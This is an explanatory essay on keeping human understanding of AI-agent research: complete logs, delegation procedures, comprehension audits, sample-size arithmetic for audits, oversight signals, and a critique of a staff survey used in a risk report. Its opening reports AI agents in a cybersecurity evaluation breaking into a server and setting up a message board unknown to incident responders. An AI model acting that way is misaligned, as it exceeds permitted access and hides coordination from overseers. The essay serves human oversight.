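Lack of understanding was only one reason for the delay. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert on 27 June, about two weeks before the break-in. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation, but the people on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised server offline and made some fixes, then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations two days later.

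OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know the agents had set up a message board or appreciate why it mattered. An internal team had seen an agent using one in late May, but this knowledge hadn't reached the people who had to act on it.

The reports appeared 37 days after OpenAI made the connection, but that period included negotiating access, assembling data, and agreeing on what OpenAI could redact. The outside investigators spent only six days on site and addressed a narrow set of questions. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR estimates that an investigation covering such questions could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

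### What complete logs can and cannot replace

Human attackers would not necessarily have been easier to investigate. If 1,200 people had spent several days on the same operation, they probably would not have left a written record of their reasoning at almost every step. METR says that AI assistance let it understand the incident "dramatically faster" and that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without it.

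The same is true of ordinary research. People forget why they chose a setting, keep patchy notes and leave for other jobs, whereas an agent's log can contain every command it ran. Other agents can search that log and take in unfamiliar material quickly. Anthropic thinks this ability helped Claude make its 800 fixes, because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar context in mind. An investigator with a full log and a good search agent may well learn what happened sooner than one who has to ask a colleague about six-month-old work.

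This helps more with some questions than others. The table shows what an agent might be able to tell the engineer from the complete logs of the near-copies experiment.

| Question | Could an agent answer it from the logs? |
|---|---|
| Did any training run crash and restart? | Yes, and he can check the passage it cites |
| Which test accounted for most of the gain? | Yes, if the logs contain the separate scores |
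| Why did the agent choose 80%? | Only if it wrote down its real reason |
| Did the agent consider legal contracts? | It can look for any mention of them, but he has to think of asking |
| Which kind of copying did the researcher mean? | No |

An agent can help most when the question is specific and a person can check the answer without repeating the search. When Claude investigated Anthropic's crashing training jobs, it could test its explanation by reproducing the crash. The engineer could similarly test an explanation involving the filter by training small models with and without the contracts the filter removed. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had no such test for most of their questions about why the agents behaved as they did.

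A log is least helpful with things the agent never considered. The agent that wrote the filter didn't look through the flagged pairs, so its log might not mention contracts. The engineer could still find the problem by looking through the removed documents himself. The novelist Robin Sloan observes in *Digital pantograph* that reading a pile of documents yourself gives you new questions as well as the answers you could get by asking a language model. An investigator can tell an agent to report anything odd, but with hundreds of unread experiments it may report more oddities than he can check, and he still has to recognise the one that matters.

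Waiting may make some investigations easier, because next year's models will probably be better at searching this year's logs. Greenblatt is pessimistic about this for misbehaving agents. He thinks the difficulty of understanding what they do is growing faster than the help available from better AI, and points out that the agents in this case at least reasoned in ordinary language, which future models may not do. AI help could keep up better on well-defined research tasks, since the agents usually have no reason to hide anything. But the number of results that depend on the unread work will grow in the meantime.

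The rule for skipping reviews should therefore use a lower k for some results than for others. For a simple, repeatable experiment with complete logs, k might even be below 1, meaning that understanding the result later would take less time than reading it now. k should be much higher for a result that depends on unexplained choices or on what someone meant by a vague request. Anyone who leaves work unread because an agent can explain it later should also make sure the team keeps the logs.

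## Keeping enough understanding while delegating

Complete logs can help a team recover its understanding later, but the team still has to decide how much to understand now. If agents worked like compilers, people could safely leave most of the code unread.

Programmers can ignore machine code because each programming language has a specification that defines what its statements mean. A compiler also normally translates the same program the same way every time, and popular compilers have so many users that someone usually finds serious faults early. A request for an AI agent to remove near-duplicates has no such specification. Similarity thresholds of 80% and 90% both satisfy the request, the agent may choose a different one each time, and no other team has tested the choice.

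Some parts of an experiment resemble compilation. Removing exact copies takes no judgement, and a short test can confirm that none remain, so the researcher can leave that code unread about as safely as a programmer ignores machine code. But she should know what the agent treated as a near-copy, because a different definition could change the experiment's result. If an experiment contained 3,000 lines of code and only five such choices, she would need to understand those choices and read only the code that implements them.

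She doesn't have to understand all five herself, since large systems have always depended on people who each knew a part. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) measures the debt against what a team needs to understand for its present or future work. By that standard, an experiment that every later model depends on can create a lot of debt, while one that nobody will use again creates almost none, even if nobody understands it. Storey lists some signs that a team understands too little: people lose track of which colleague knows what, only one person can explain an important system, or a change has effects that its author didn't expect.

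### Is there a minimum?

In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed that no AI system should improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, so a company can't honour this principle just by having someone click "approve". But they don't say how much understanding makes an approval meaningful.

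In *Position*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the least a person must understand about a task to oversee an AI system doing it and take responsibility for the result. Someone below the threshold provides "empty oversight", still approving each step but unable to find or correct a serious mistake. The threshold depends on the field and the person's role. The table applies its three parts to the near-copies experiment.

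| Ability | Question the researcher should be able to answer |
|---|---|
| Verifying a result beyond its surface plausibility | Does a 1.2-point average gain show that filtering helps in general? |
| Reconstructing the reasoning without an AI summary | How could removing these documents have changed the scores? |
| Recognising when to stop | What finding would make her keep the filter out of the training program? |

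Lin and colleagues believe that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another, and they expect oversight to collapse suddenly once understanding falls too low. They base this argument on earlier research and don't report an experiment that locates the threshold. The programming experiments suggest a more gradual decline: people found somewhat fewer errors in code they had made with AI than in their own, and fewer still in code they had never seen. Both could be true, because understanding may fade slowly without anyone noticing until something breaks. A team can also fall below the threshold suddenly when the only person who understood a system leaves.

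Nobody can yet tell a team where its threshold lies, but the team can choose one. Lin and colleagues suggest listing what the responsible person must be able to explain, checking that they can explain it without AI help, and deciding in advance what would count as failure. For software, their example of failure is that "debugging collapses into re-delegation". Lyu and colleagues saw something similar when teams handed broken code back to an AI system. A person who fails such a check probably couldn't handle a real emergency, though passing it wouldn't prove that they could.

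### Before the agent starts

A researcher who wants to delegate an experiment and still understand what matters could do the following:

1. Write down what result she expects and what would count against it.
2. Split the task where a choice could change the answer.
3. Have the agent record its decisions, the paths it rejected and the runs that failed.
4. Read in full what later work will rest on, and a random sample of the rest.
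5. Explain the result to a colleague without AI help.
6. Record who understands it.

Nobody seems to have tested this procedure as a whole. The evidence for its parts comes mostly from programming and from people's accounts of what works for them.

Writing down what she expects takes perhaps ten minutes and gives her something to compare the result with. She might predict that removing near-copies will raise the average by up to one point, spread over most of the six tests, and decide that a gain on one test alone would not count as support. Medical researchers register the main outcome of a trial in advance for a similar reason, since they may be tempted to change the question once they have seen the results. The nearest evidence from AI-assisted work comes from the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, where participants who wrote their own request found errors faster than those who pasted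 in the task description. But more engaged participants may have been more likely both to write their own request and to find errors quickly, and nobody seems to have tested whether written predictions help people catch an agent's mistakes.

A prediction becomes a formality when it is too vague to be wrong. For example, "filtering should help" is consistent with any gain. A researcher in a hurry can also have the agent write the prediction for her. A colleague can check in a few seconds that the prediction includes a number and a result that would change the researcher's mind.

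She should split the task at points where two competent people might decide differently. In the near-copies experiment, the agent could stop after flagging documents and before training any models, so that she can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. In the earlier example of a task three times the usual length, the expected loss from errors was 3.6 hours, from a 6% chance of losing 60 hours. Suppose she splits that task into three parts, each with a 2% chance of an error that wastes 20 hours, and catches any error before the next part begins. The expected loss falls to 1.2 hours, not counting the time she spends checking.

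The stops also make her wait longer for the result. If an agent works for six hours but stops twice, and she takes three hours to reply each time, the result arrives after twelve hours. The agent can use some of the time between her replies for work that doesn't depend on her answer. Practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues recommend a similar limit for code, such as never generating more code than one can review in a sitting, but Tavantzis and colleagues did not test whether this preserves understanding.

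If an agent stops for approval too often, the person reviewing its work will probably start approving without checking. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), she has to judge each decision as an expert would while keeping track of the agent's goals, its plan and what it has already done. Current interfaces give little help with this. Two or three stops that she takes seriously are better than twenty, and at each one she should look at some raw material, such as a batch of flagged documents, before she reads the agent's recommendation. She also has to set at least one stop herself, because an agent that found nothing odd about the 80% figure would not stop to ask about it.

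Exploratory research is harder to split because nobody knows where it will lead. Agents may follow a dozen branches at once, and one early mistake can spoil every branch that depends on it. A sensible place to stop is just before they drop some branches to pursue others, since that decision depends most on the researcher's judgement and is the hardest to trace later.

### What the agent should record

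To supervise such work, the researcher needs to know what the agent chose, what it left out and how closely it followed her request. The agent can record most of this as it works.

| The agent records | The researcher can judge |
|---|---|
| Each important decision and the main alternative | Whether another choice could change the answer |
| Paths it tried and dropped | Whether it gave up too early |
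| Obvious paths it never tried | Whether the conclusion goes beyond the experiments |
| Departures from her request | Whether it answered a different question |
| Every run, including failed and repeated ones | Whether the reported run is typical |

A list of all the runs can greatly change how convincing a result looks. Suppose filtering has no effect and the agent tries 20 thresholds, each with an independent 5% chance of producing an impressive gain by luck. The chance of at least one such gain is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The same gain would be much better evidence if the agent had tried only one threshold, but a reader who never hears about the other 19 can't tell the two cases apart.

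Storey recommends short records of what people decided, why, and what they chose not to do. For an agent's work, such a record takes almost no human time to write and perhaps ten minutes to read. In the 69-participant experiment, the loss of understanding was clearest on questions about reasons, so recording reasons addresses the right problem, but the experiment didn't test whether records fix it.

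An agent can fill such a record with trivia. If it lists 200 decisions, the threshold may appear at number 140, between two choices of file name. The researcher could ask for at most ten, ranked by how much the conclusion depends on them. More seriously, an agent may invent a reason for a decision. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues considers a confident invention worse than an admission that the AI doesn't know. If the agent writes down each reason before it sees the results, it at least can't fit the explanation to the outcome. The team should also keep the original logs, so that somebody can compare a few entries with what the agent did.

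### Reading, explaining and naming

Reading takes the most time, at two hours per result in the earlier examples. Reading in full means going through the decision record, the separate scores and the code behind the important choices, but not every line of the log. The programming experiments are only indirect evidence for reading in full, since nobody seems to have compared people who read an agent's research this way with people who read a summary.

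A researcher can't always tell which results later work will rest on. An experiment she expects to throw away in March may become part of the company's training program in April. A team can require whoever first builds on an unread result to read it or find a colleague who has. This rule fails if an agent builds on the result and nobody notices, so agents would need to flag any unread work they use.

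A random sample of the remaining results shows roughly how often they contain errors. If 10% of them did, the chance of reading 30 without finding an error would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. A clean sample of 30 therefore suggests that the error rate is below 10%. But if the rate were 5%, she would still have a 21% chance of a clean sample. If it were 2%, she would have to read about 150 results to bring that chance down to about 5%, which would take 300 of her 480 hours. These figures hold only if she spots every error in the results she reads. A small sample can therefore help her notice that an agent has become unreliable without taking too much of her time, but it can't establish that errors are rare enough to ignore. If she picks the shortest results, the sample won't reliably show even that an agent has become unreliable, so a program should choose the sample after the work is finished.

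Explaining a result aloud takes two people about 15 minutes, and Rozenblit and Keil's experiments suggest that it would expose some false confidence. People in those experiments rated their understanding of everyday devices lower after trying to explain them. Telling researchers beforehand which work they will have to explain may also help, although the evidence comes from memory tests, which are far simpler than a research project. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 participants. People who offloaded part of a task, instead of holding it in their heads, performed better but remembered less in a surprise memory test. The loss almost vanished when people who had to offload knew that the test was coming.

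Some programmers have automated this step with an agent that quizzes the developer about generated code and blocks the change until the developer can explain it. This is one version of what Tavantzis and colleagues call a comprehension gate. They advise filling gaps in the developer's understanding before merging, rather than rejecting the work. People can easily pass a gate without thinking, for instance by repeating the agent's summary. Lin and colleagues expect generic answers when an organisation rewards speed, and suggest asking only about work that is new, uncertain or important. The questions should also be specific to the case, such as "What would happen if we doubled the legal text?", which the researcher can't answer by reciting a 1.2-point gain. In a formal audit, an independent person would ask such questions.

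Recording who understands a result takes a minute and helps colleagues find that person. Practitioners in the same review suggest that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before a team deploys it. For work that many others depend on, two would be safer, since one may leave. The record becomes useless if people enter the name of whoever requested the work, or of a manager who has never seen it. Lin and colleagues warn that such a person is only somebody to blame. A team should therefore allow "nobody" as an entry and remove a name when the person leaves or the work changes substantially. An accurate list with many "nobody" entries would be more useful than a list with a name in every entry, because it would show the team which results nobody understands. Nobody seems to have tested whether keeping such a list improves anything.

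### What summaries leave out

Even a researcher who follows this procedure will get most of her information from summaries. Lermen argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (2026) that people can oversee large numbers of fast agents only if something compresses the agents' output. He imagines 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, which together make about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time would manage about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of the output. If the number of agents grows with the world's computing power, the share those people could read falls to about one millionth by 2030.

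The estimate gives a sense of how much a summary would have to omit, although it assumes that computing power never sits idle. Nobody needs to read everything, just as a manager doesn't need a transcript of a colleague's thoughts. But at ten thousand to one, a 750,000-word log becomes 75 words, enough for the question, the threshold, the gain and perhaps one caveat. Whoever summarizes the near-copies experiment has to choose whether that caveat is the restart, the older filter or the single test behind the gain, and the researcher can't judge the choice because she doesn't know what the alternatives were.

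Caveats are especially likely to disappear when agents summarise other agents' summaries. If a caveat has a 70% chance of surviving each round, it reaches the researcher after three rounds only about a third of the time. The main finding will usually survive all three, so the final summary makes the work look more certain than it is. Lermen adds that people stop double-checking after the first few outputs turn out to be correct, and an accurate summary of a routine experiment gives them good reason to expect the next summary to be accurate too.

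She can ask for a summary that is harder to misread. It could answer a fixed set of questions she wrote before the work began, give the measurements before interpretation, and link each claim to a passage in the log. A different model could write it from the log without seeing the first agent's conclusions. She could also open the log at a random place now and then and check whether the summary prepared her for what she finds. These precautions are reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested how much they help with research.

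AI can also explain its output in more depth when someone asks. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, and found that people blame AI for cognitive debt but also use it to reduce that debt. They do this by having models explain unfamiliar code, produce video walkthroughs, set quizzes and argue against their own proposals. But the researchers caution that a plausible explanation may not lead to lasting understanding. One source calls generated explanations a useful starting point but no substitute for the team "deciding what it believes".

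These sources show what practitioners recommend, but the review did not test whether the practices work. The sources' agreement is also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many of them respond to a single blog post by Storey, a co-author of the review. The post popularised the term "cognitive debt", and publication peaked the month after it appeared. Storey's advice is to "resist the automation of understanding", because a team with fluent AI-written documentation can appear to understand its system when nobody does.

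The same tool can have both effects because, as the trial by Shen and Tamkin suggests, a lot depends on whether people use it to understand the work or just to get it done. A researcher may therefore learn more from asking an agent a few questions than from reading several pages it wrote unprompted. She would still have to check the answers that matter.

### A map instead of a page

A diagram might preserve things that a written summary loses. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) built an interface that shows a software project as a map of its main functions, joined by labelled arrows, beside the chat with a coding agent. As the agent changes the code, the map updates and highlights the affected parts. The researchers randomly assigned 16 developers to work with or without the map, and each used the agent to make three successive additions to an existing program. The developers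 then answered questions about the project, which they could still look at but not change.

| Median result | With the map | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they had just built | 6 of 16 points | 5.5 of 16 points |
| How parts of the project relate | 7.5 of 18 points | 4 of 18 points |
| Where exactly something is in the code | 0.5 of 5 points | 2 of 5 points |
| Extra time on later tasks, compared with the first | 0.4 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

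The map did not noticeably improve overall understanding. Map users may have paid more attention to relationships and less to exact locations, but with eight people in each group, both differences could be due to chance. The difference in pace was clearer, and Chou and colleagues interpret it as a sign that map users carried their understanding from one task to the next instead of rebuilding it each time. Language models marked the answers, and no person scored them independently.

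The low scores in both groups may be more informative. All 16 developers passed every automatic test on time, yet the typical participant earned little more than a third of the points on questions about features they had just had an agent build. Some of the questions may have been very hard, and the study had no comparison group that wrote the code by hand. Still, this is another case of people delivering working software that they could not explain well.

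The map is a summary, because a language model decides which functions and connections to show. Users seem to have treated it with some caution. They checked details through chat, code and tests, and after 19 updates that named affected parts, they looked into one of those parts only nine times before their next request. For research, a similar map could show which results depend on which, which prose conveys poorly. A map of an agent's own steps might also make its log easier to search. Five people who tried one for *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) preferred it to a text display, but they all used the text display first, and their preference doesn't show that they understood the map.

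### The near-copies experiment again

The table shows what the researcher could have learned from each step if she had followed the procedure when she first asked about near-copies. The times are invented.

| Step | What she does | Minutes | What she could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Predicts a gain of up to one point across most tests | 10 | A gain from one test contradicts her prediction |
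| Stop before training | Looks through 50 flagged pairs | 20 | The filter removes contracts with different terms |
| Agent's record | Reads ten decisions and a list of runs | 10 | One run crashed and restarted |
| Full reading | Reads the filter, the data-loading code and all six scores | 60 | An older filter already drops exact copies |
| Explanation | Answers a colleague's questions | 15 | She doesn't know whether the restart repeated any data |
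| Names | Enters herself and the colleague | 5 | |

The total is two hours, compared with several days to do the experiment by hand. She needs some luck at the stop before training. If contracts make up one in ten of the flagged pairs, 50 random pairs will almost certainly include one, but if they make up one in fifty, the chance is about 64%. She also has to look at the pairs closely enough to recognise that two contracts with the same boilerplate are different documents, though this requires no special expertise.

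The example makes the procedure look better than it is, because the steps were chosen after the faults were known. She could complete all six steps without noticing that the training data contained some of the test questions, unless somebody thought to check. She also wouldn't learn whether a gain in two small models carries over to a large one.

She would spend two hours only on experiments she expects to build on. For one she expects to throw away, she might write a prediction, glance at the result and enter "nobody" as the person who understands it, which takes ten minutes. If she expects to build on a quarter of her experiments, and still needs an hour to specify each task, she finishes about 295 in 12 weeks and understands about 74 of them. She marks the other 221 "nobody", so a colleague who wants to build on one knows to read it first.

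## Testing whether the responsible people understand the work

A list of names shows who is supposed to understand each result, but the people on it may be wrong about whether they do. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed checking this with a "comprehension audit", in which independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't, the company has to stop building on the work until they can.

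Anthropic and OpenAI are already certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within organisations, but its auditors check management processes, not what staff understand. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. From the second level up, auditors would spend months with a company and could interview staff about how its processes work in practice. Bodkin and colleagues know of no scheme that tests whether staff understand the research itself. Some industries do test their staff, as nuclear power does with plant operators, but those staff run machines whose principles engineers understand well.

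### From selection to the meeting

The auditors examine a "contribution", a unit of work that changes the company's products or beliefs and that a person or team is accountable for. It could be a finished experiment and its conclusion, a new dataset, or a change to how the company trains its models. A single contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, no matter how much of it agents did.

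By this definition, the near-copies experiment counts as a contribution once the team builds the filter into its training program. A quick test that nobody acts on arguably doesn't count. So the researcher who entered "nobody" for 221 of her 295 results would fail an audit on those 221 only if colleagues had started relying on them without reading them.

Auditors need as much technical skill as the people they question, and they get the same onboarding as new technical staff. They choose some contributions at random and others because the work is important or shows signs of thin review. They then read the code, results and development history without telling the team. They may use AI for this, but they have to understand the work well enough to question the team themselves. If they find that the risk is low or that people clearly understood the work, they can drop the audit and write a short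 report explaining why, unless they chose the contribution at random.

The team hears about the audit only then. The meeting should follow soon enough that nobody has time to learn the work from scratch, though Bodkin and colleagues don't specify a number of days. The company proposes who will attend, and the auditors can add anyone who did a substantial part of the work. The meeting might last up to ninety minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Contributors may use AI to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They also have to disclose anything they learned after the team accepted the work, because the auditors want to know what people understood at that point.

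This last rule is hard to enforce, since a meeting shows only what people know that day. Someone may have understood an experiment in March and forgotten it by September. The auditors can look for evidence from the time of the experiment, but a decision record written by an agent doesn't show that anybody read it. The researcher's own prediction, or a question she asked after looking through flagged documents, would be better evidence.

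### How much the contributors must know

Bodkin and colleagues set three depths of understanding. The last column applies them to the near-copies experiment.

| Depth required | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the code behaves, and how the team made its decisions | What the filter removes, and why the threshold is 80% |
| Familiarity | The key findings and the analysis of results | Where the 1.2-point gain came from |
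| Limited | The inner workings of models and the root causes of their behaviour | Why a model trained on filtered data answers certain questions better |

No single person has to know everything, but each important aspect of the work needs at least one contributor who can answer questions about it. Nobody fully understands why large neural networks behave as they do, so contributors only need to know as much about this as the rest of the field does (third row).

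The requirements in the first two rows seem reversed for research. The team has to understand its code deeply but only be familiar with its findings, although other people usually act on the findings. A researcher who understood the filter thoroughly but had not noticed that one test accounted for the gain might receive only a recommendation to be more careful. A company that adopts the idea could require deep understanding of the evidence for the main conclusion.

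### Grades and consequences

| Outcome | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Somebody could answer adequately on every important aspect | None, though auditors may recommend improvements |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a less critical part, or one that a departing colleague left | A manager has to close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | A critical gap, or generally weak understanding of an important part | The team stops developing the contribution, and the company stops releasing anything that depends on it |
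| Unable to assess | The meeting did not take place in time | The same restrictions as for a failure, until it does |

The pause after a failure covers internal use as well as public releases. An executive becomes responsible for fixing the problem by a set date, and the company can lift the restrictions once the auditors confirm that the team now understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases.

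The team can ask for corrections to the draft report and then appeal to a review board. The restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The board should mainly use the record of the original meeting, because a second meeting would give the team more time to study.

When someone leaves, colleagues who continue to develop that person's work have a limited time to show that they understand it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest two months for important systems. In the near-copies example, this rule would have required someone to learn how the filter worked soon after the researcher changed teams, long before customers complained about contracts.

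A pause could be extremely expensive. By September, the company's newest model depends on the filter, so a failed audit of one small experiment could stop that model's release. That risk gives the company a strong reason to keep track of what its staff understand, but it also gives auditors a reason to hesitate before failing anything important. Bodkin and colleagues leave much of the detail about severity and escalation to each company's safety framework.

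### An invented audit of the near-copies experiment

Suppose auditors pick the near-copies experiment in April, a month after the team accepted it. All the questions and answers here are invented.

| Question | Passing answer | Failing answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the filter remove? | Any document that shares 80% of its phrases with another, including some contracts with different terms | Near-copies, but she can't say what the agent treated as one |
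| Why 80%? | The agent proposed it, and she kept it after looking through 50 flagged pairs | The agent presumably tested several values |
| Did anything go wrong during training? | One run crashed, and a colleague confirmed that it had not repeated any documents after restarting | The summary didn't mention any problems |
| How good is the evidence? | Weak, because nearly all of the gain is on one test and they trained only one pair of models | The average rose by 1.2 points |

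A capable researcher who had read the agent's summary carefully could give all the failing answers, and some of them are true. They fail because she can't explain the basis for them when the auditors ask.

Bodkin and colleagues include a sample audit, which Claude wrote and they edited. In it, a team lead describes a program that runs experiments, ranks them by a combined score and passes on the best model. The lead explains why the team chose a combined score and adds that the program leaves out any run that stops early. An auditor asks to see where the code does this. A colleague opens the code and finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a broken run could beat runs that finished. Nobody in the room knows whether this has ever happened. The team fails the audit, although a reviewer had approved every pull request and all the tests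 had passed.

The audit tests only understanding, so a pass doesn't mean that the result is right. In the last passing answer in the table, the researcher's experiment is weak, but she passes because she knows that it is weak and why. In a second sample audit, an engineer discards an odd test run as an outlier, admits that they can't justify this, and still passes with a recommendation to be more rigorous. Bodkin and colleagues separate mistakes of judgement from lack of understanding so that people have less reason to hide weaknesses.

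### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a small share of a company's research, so they need to know how many contributions to pick. Suppose a fraction f of all contributions would fail and the auditors choose at random. Each audit then has a chance of 1 − f of ending in a pass, and the chance that all n of them do is (1 − f)^n. If the auditors want to find at least one failure with probability D, the chance of finding none must be at most 1 − D:

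(1 − f)^n ≤ 1 − D

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − f), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − f)

For f = 0.25 and D = 0.99, this is −4.605 / −0.2877, or just over 16, so the auditors need 17 audits. For f = 0.05, they need 90. Bodkin and colleagues give these numbers for other cases:

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
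|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula assumes that an audit always exposes a team that doesn't understand its work. If half of such teams pass anyway, a true rate of 25% looks like 12.5%, and the auditors need 35 audits instead of 17. Auditors may also fail a team that does understand its work. If this happened in 5% of audits, 17 audits would have a 58% chance of producing at least one failure at a company where every team understood its work.

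The results also have to be independent. Suppose a quarter of a company's teams understand none of their work and the others understand all of it. If the auditors pick 17 contributions from across the company, they will still almost certainly find a failure. If they save preparation time by taking all 17 from one randomly chosen team, the chance of finding one drops to 25%.

A single failure is weak evidence of how common failures are. One failure in 17 audits is a rate of about 6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 29%. A company with this result might have a single confused team, or it might not understand a quarter of its research. It would need about 100 random audits to narrow this down. If six failed, the interval would run from about 2% to 13%.

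Auditors can find failures faster by looking where they expect them. Suppose 5% of all contributions would fail an audit, but 25% of those with few review comments would. Auditing only contributions with few comments reduces the number of audits needed for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure from 90 to 17. The failure rate in that group would overstate the rate for the whole company, so auditors should count their random audits separately.

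Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits, which would give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if one contribution in ten would fail. Two auditors would work on it full-time for about three months. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's staff time, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per contribution. At two audits a week, the same pair would need 45 weeks to do 90 audits, and by then the company might have replaced much of the work they examined first.

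In the pilot, the two auditors would grade separately and should agree at least 90% of the time. A failed audit would not stop any work, so the pilot could not show whether a company would accept a costly pause. Bodkin and colleagues admit that if the auditors found no gaps, either the staff understood their work or the audit was too easy. They could find out which by also questioning some people about contributions they had no part in, since the audit would be too easy if those people passed too.

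A small team can use this method without outside auditors. Once a week, a colleague from another team could pick an accepted result at random and spend half an hour questioning whoever is responsible for it. Over 17 weeks, these checks would have a fair chance of revealing a widespread problem, though a friendly colleague will probably be more lenient than a stranger.

### Cheaper signals

Fifty hours per contribution is too much for routine use, so a company will also want indicators it can collect from all its work. Chan and colleagues propose several measures of automation and oversight, and Bodkin and colleagues add measures a company could derive from transcripts of its staff's sessions with agents.

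| Signal | What the company records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | How much AI speeds up each kind of task, including oversight | People misjudge the effect, and stop mentioning tasks they no longer consider part of their job |
| Time allocation | Hours spent on each activity, including reviewing AI output | An hour of careful reading looks the same as an hour of scrolling |
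| AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI proposed the options, analysed them or made a recommendation that people adopted | People may understate the AI's role to protect their reputation |
| Defect retrospectives | Defects in AI-generated work, sorted by how much review it had | People find fewer defects in work that they don't examine |
| Agent transcripts | How precisely people specify tasks, question the agent, inspect output and revise documentation | A confused person may ask more questions than one who understands |

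The comparison of defects is the most informative of these and also the easiest to misread. Suppose a team carefully reads 100 analyses and leaves another 100 unread, and ten in each group are wrong. Reviewers find eight of the errors in the first group, and over the following year people happen to notice three in the second. The company then records a defect rate of 8% for the reviewed work and 3% for the unread work, which makes review look harmful. People also tend to review risky work more closely, which would distort the comparison in the same direction. The company can avoid both problems by choosing at random which analyses get a full review, and later having the same people check a sample from each group with equal care.

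Chan and colleagues also suggest recording when people discovered each defect. A growing delay in discovery could be an early sign that nobody understands the work, even if the number of defects stays the same. But they rate such retrospectives as the most laborious of their oversight measures, partly because reasonable people disagree about what counts as a defect in research.

To measure time allocation, software would classify what is on a researcher's screen. It would miss thinking done away from the screen, and researchers may reasonably object to the surveillance. A fall in reading time would still be worth investigating if the amount of work was growing. If a team's output tripled while its reading time stayed level, its members could not be reading each piece as closely as before unless they read three times faster.

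A company could track AI's part in major decisions by adding a short questionnaire to the form that people already sign before a large training run. One possible answer is that they adopted the AI's recommendation without significant changes. That answer is useful, but it doesn't show that they failed to understand the decision, because someone may accept a recommendation unchanged after checking it and agreeing. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) proposes that scientists briefly record, as they work, which choices AI shaped. These records would be more reliable than answers from memory, and an auditor could ask about a few entries.

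Transcripts are useful because companies already have them. They show whether the researcher gave the agent two sentences or a page of instructions, and whether she ever asked about the threshold. But they miss what people read and think outside their sessions with the agent. The trial by Shen and Tamkin also suggested that asking a lot of questions doesn't prove understanding, and staff who know that the company counts their questions can ask more just to raise the count. Bodkin and colleagues offer their measures only as hints about where to audit, and nobody has tested most of them. They suggest comparing the measures with audit results to see which ones predict a lack of understanding.

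### What one staff survey could not show

The easiest test would be to ask people whether they understand their work. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, shows how little a company may learn from a survey. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model was too capable for most of the company's tests of autonomous work to be informative, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

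The lowest answer that employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The survey would have produced the same result whether all 16 thought the chance was 40% or 1%. Employees also read at the start that the survey was a main input into deciding whether the model had reached a more dangerous capability level, and the table with the crucial question covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thinks this wording may have nudged people towards lower estimates.

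Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Rechecking only the unwelcome answers can only shift the results toward the answer a company wants.

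METR also doubts, based on its earlier experiments with software developers, that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work. It concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, mostly because of its own evaluations and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research in the months since its release.

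The survey was about what a model could do, but a survey about people's understanding could easily have the same faults. Respondents might also overrate their own understanding. Participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues typically gave themselves full marks for understanding programs in which they then missed errors. A company would learn more from questions with answers it can check. For example, it could pick an accepted experiment at random and ask the person responsible which of the six tests improved most. This takes two minutes, and a wrong answer is hard to explain away.

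### Cramming, blame and competition

A team with a few days' notice can cram, and AI makes this easier because an agent can explain the code and predict the auditors' questions. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, unscripted follow-up questions and the ban on AI-generated answers to expose people who have only rehearsed. A team that passes by cramming at least ends up understanding the contribution it was asked about, but auditors use a few contributions to judge hundreds of others that nobody has crammed for.

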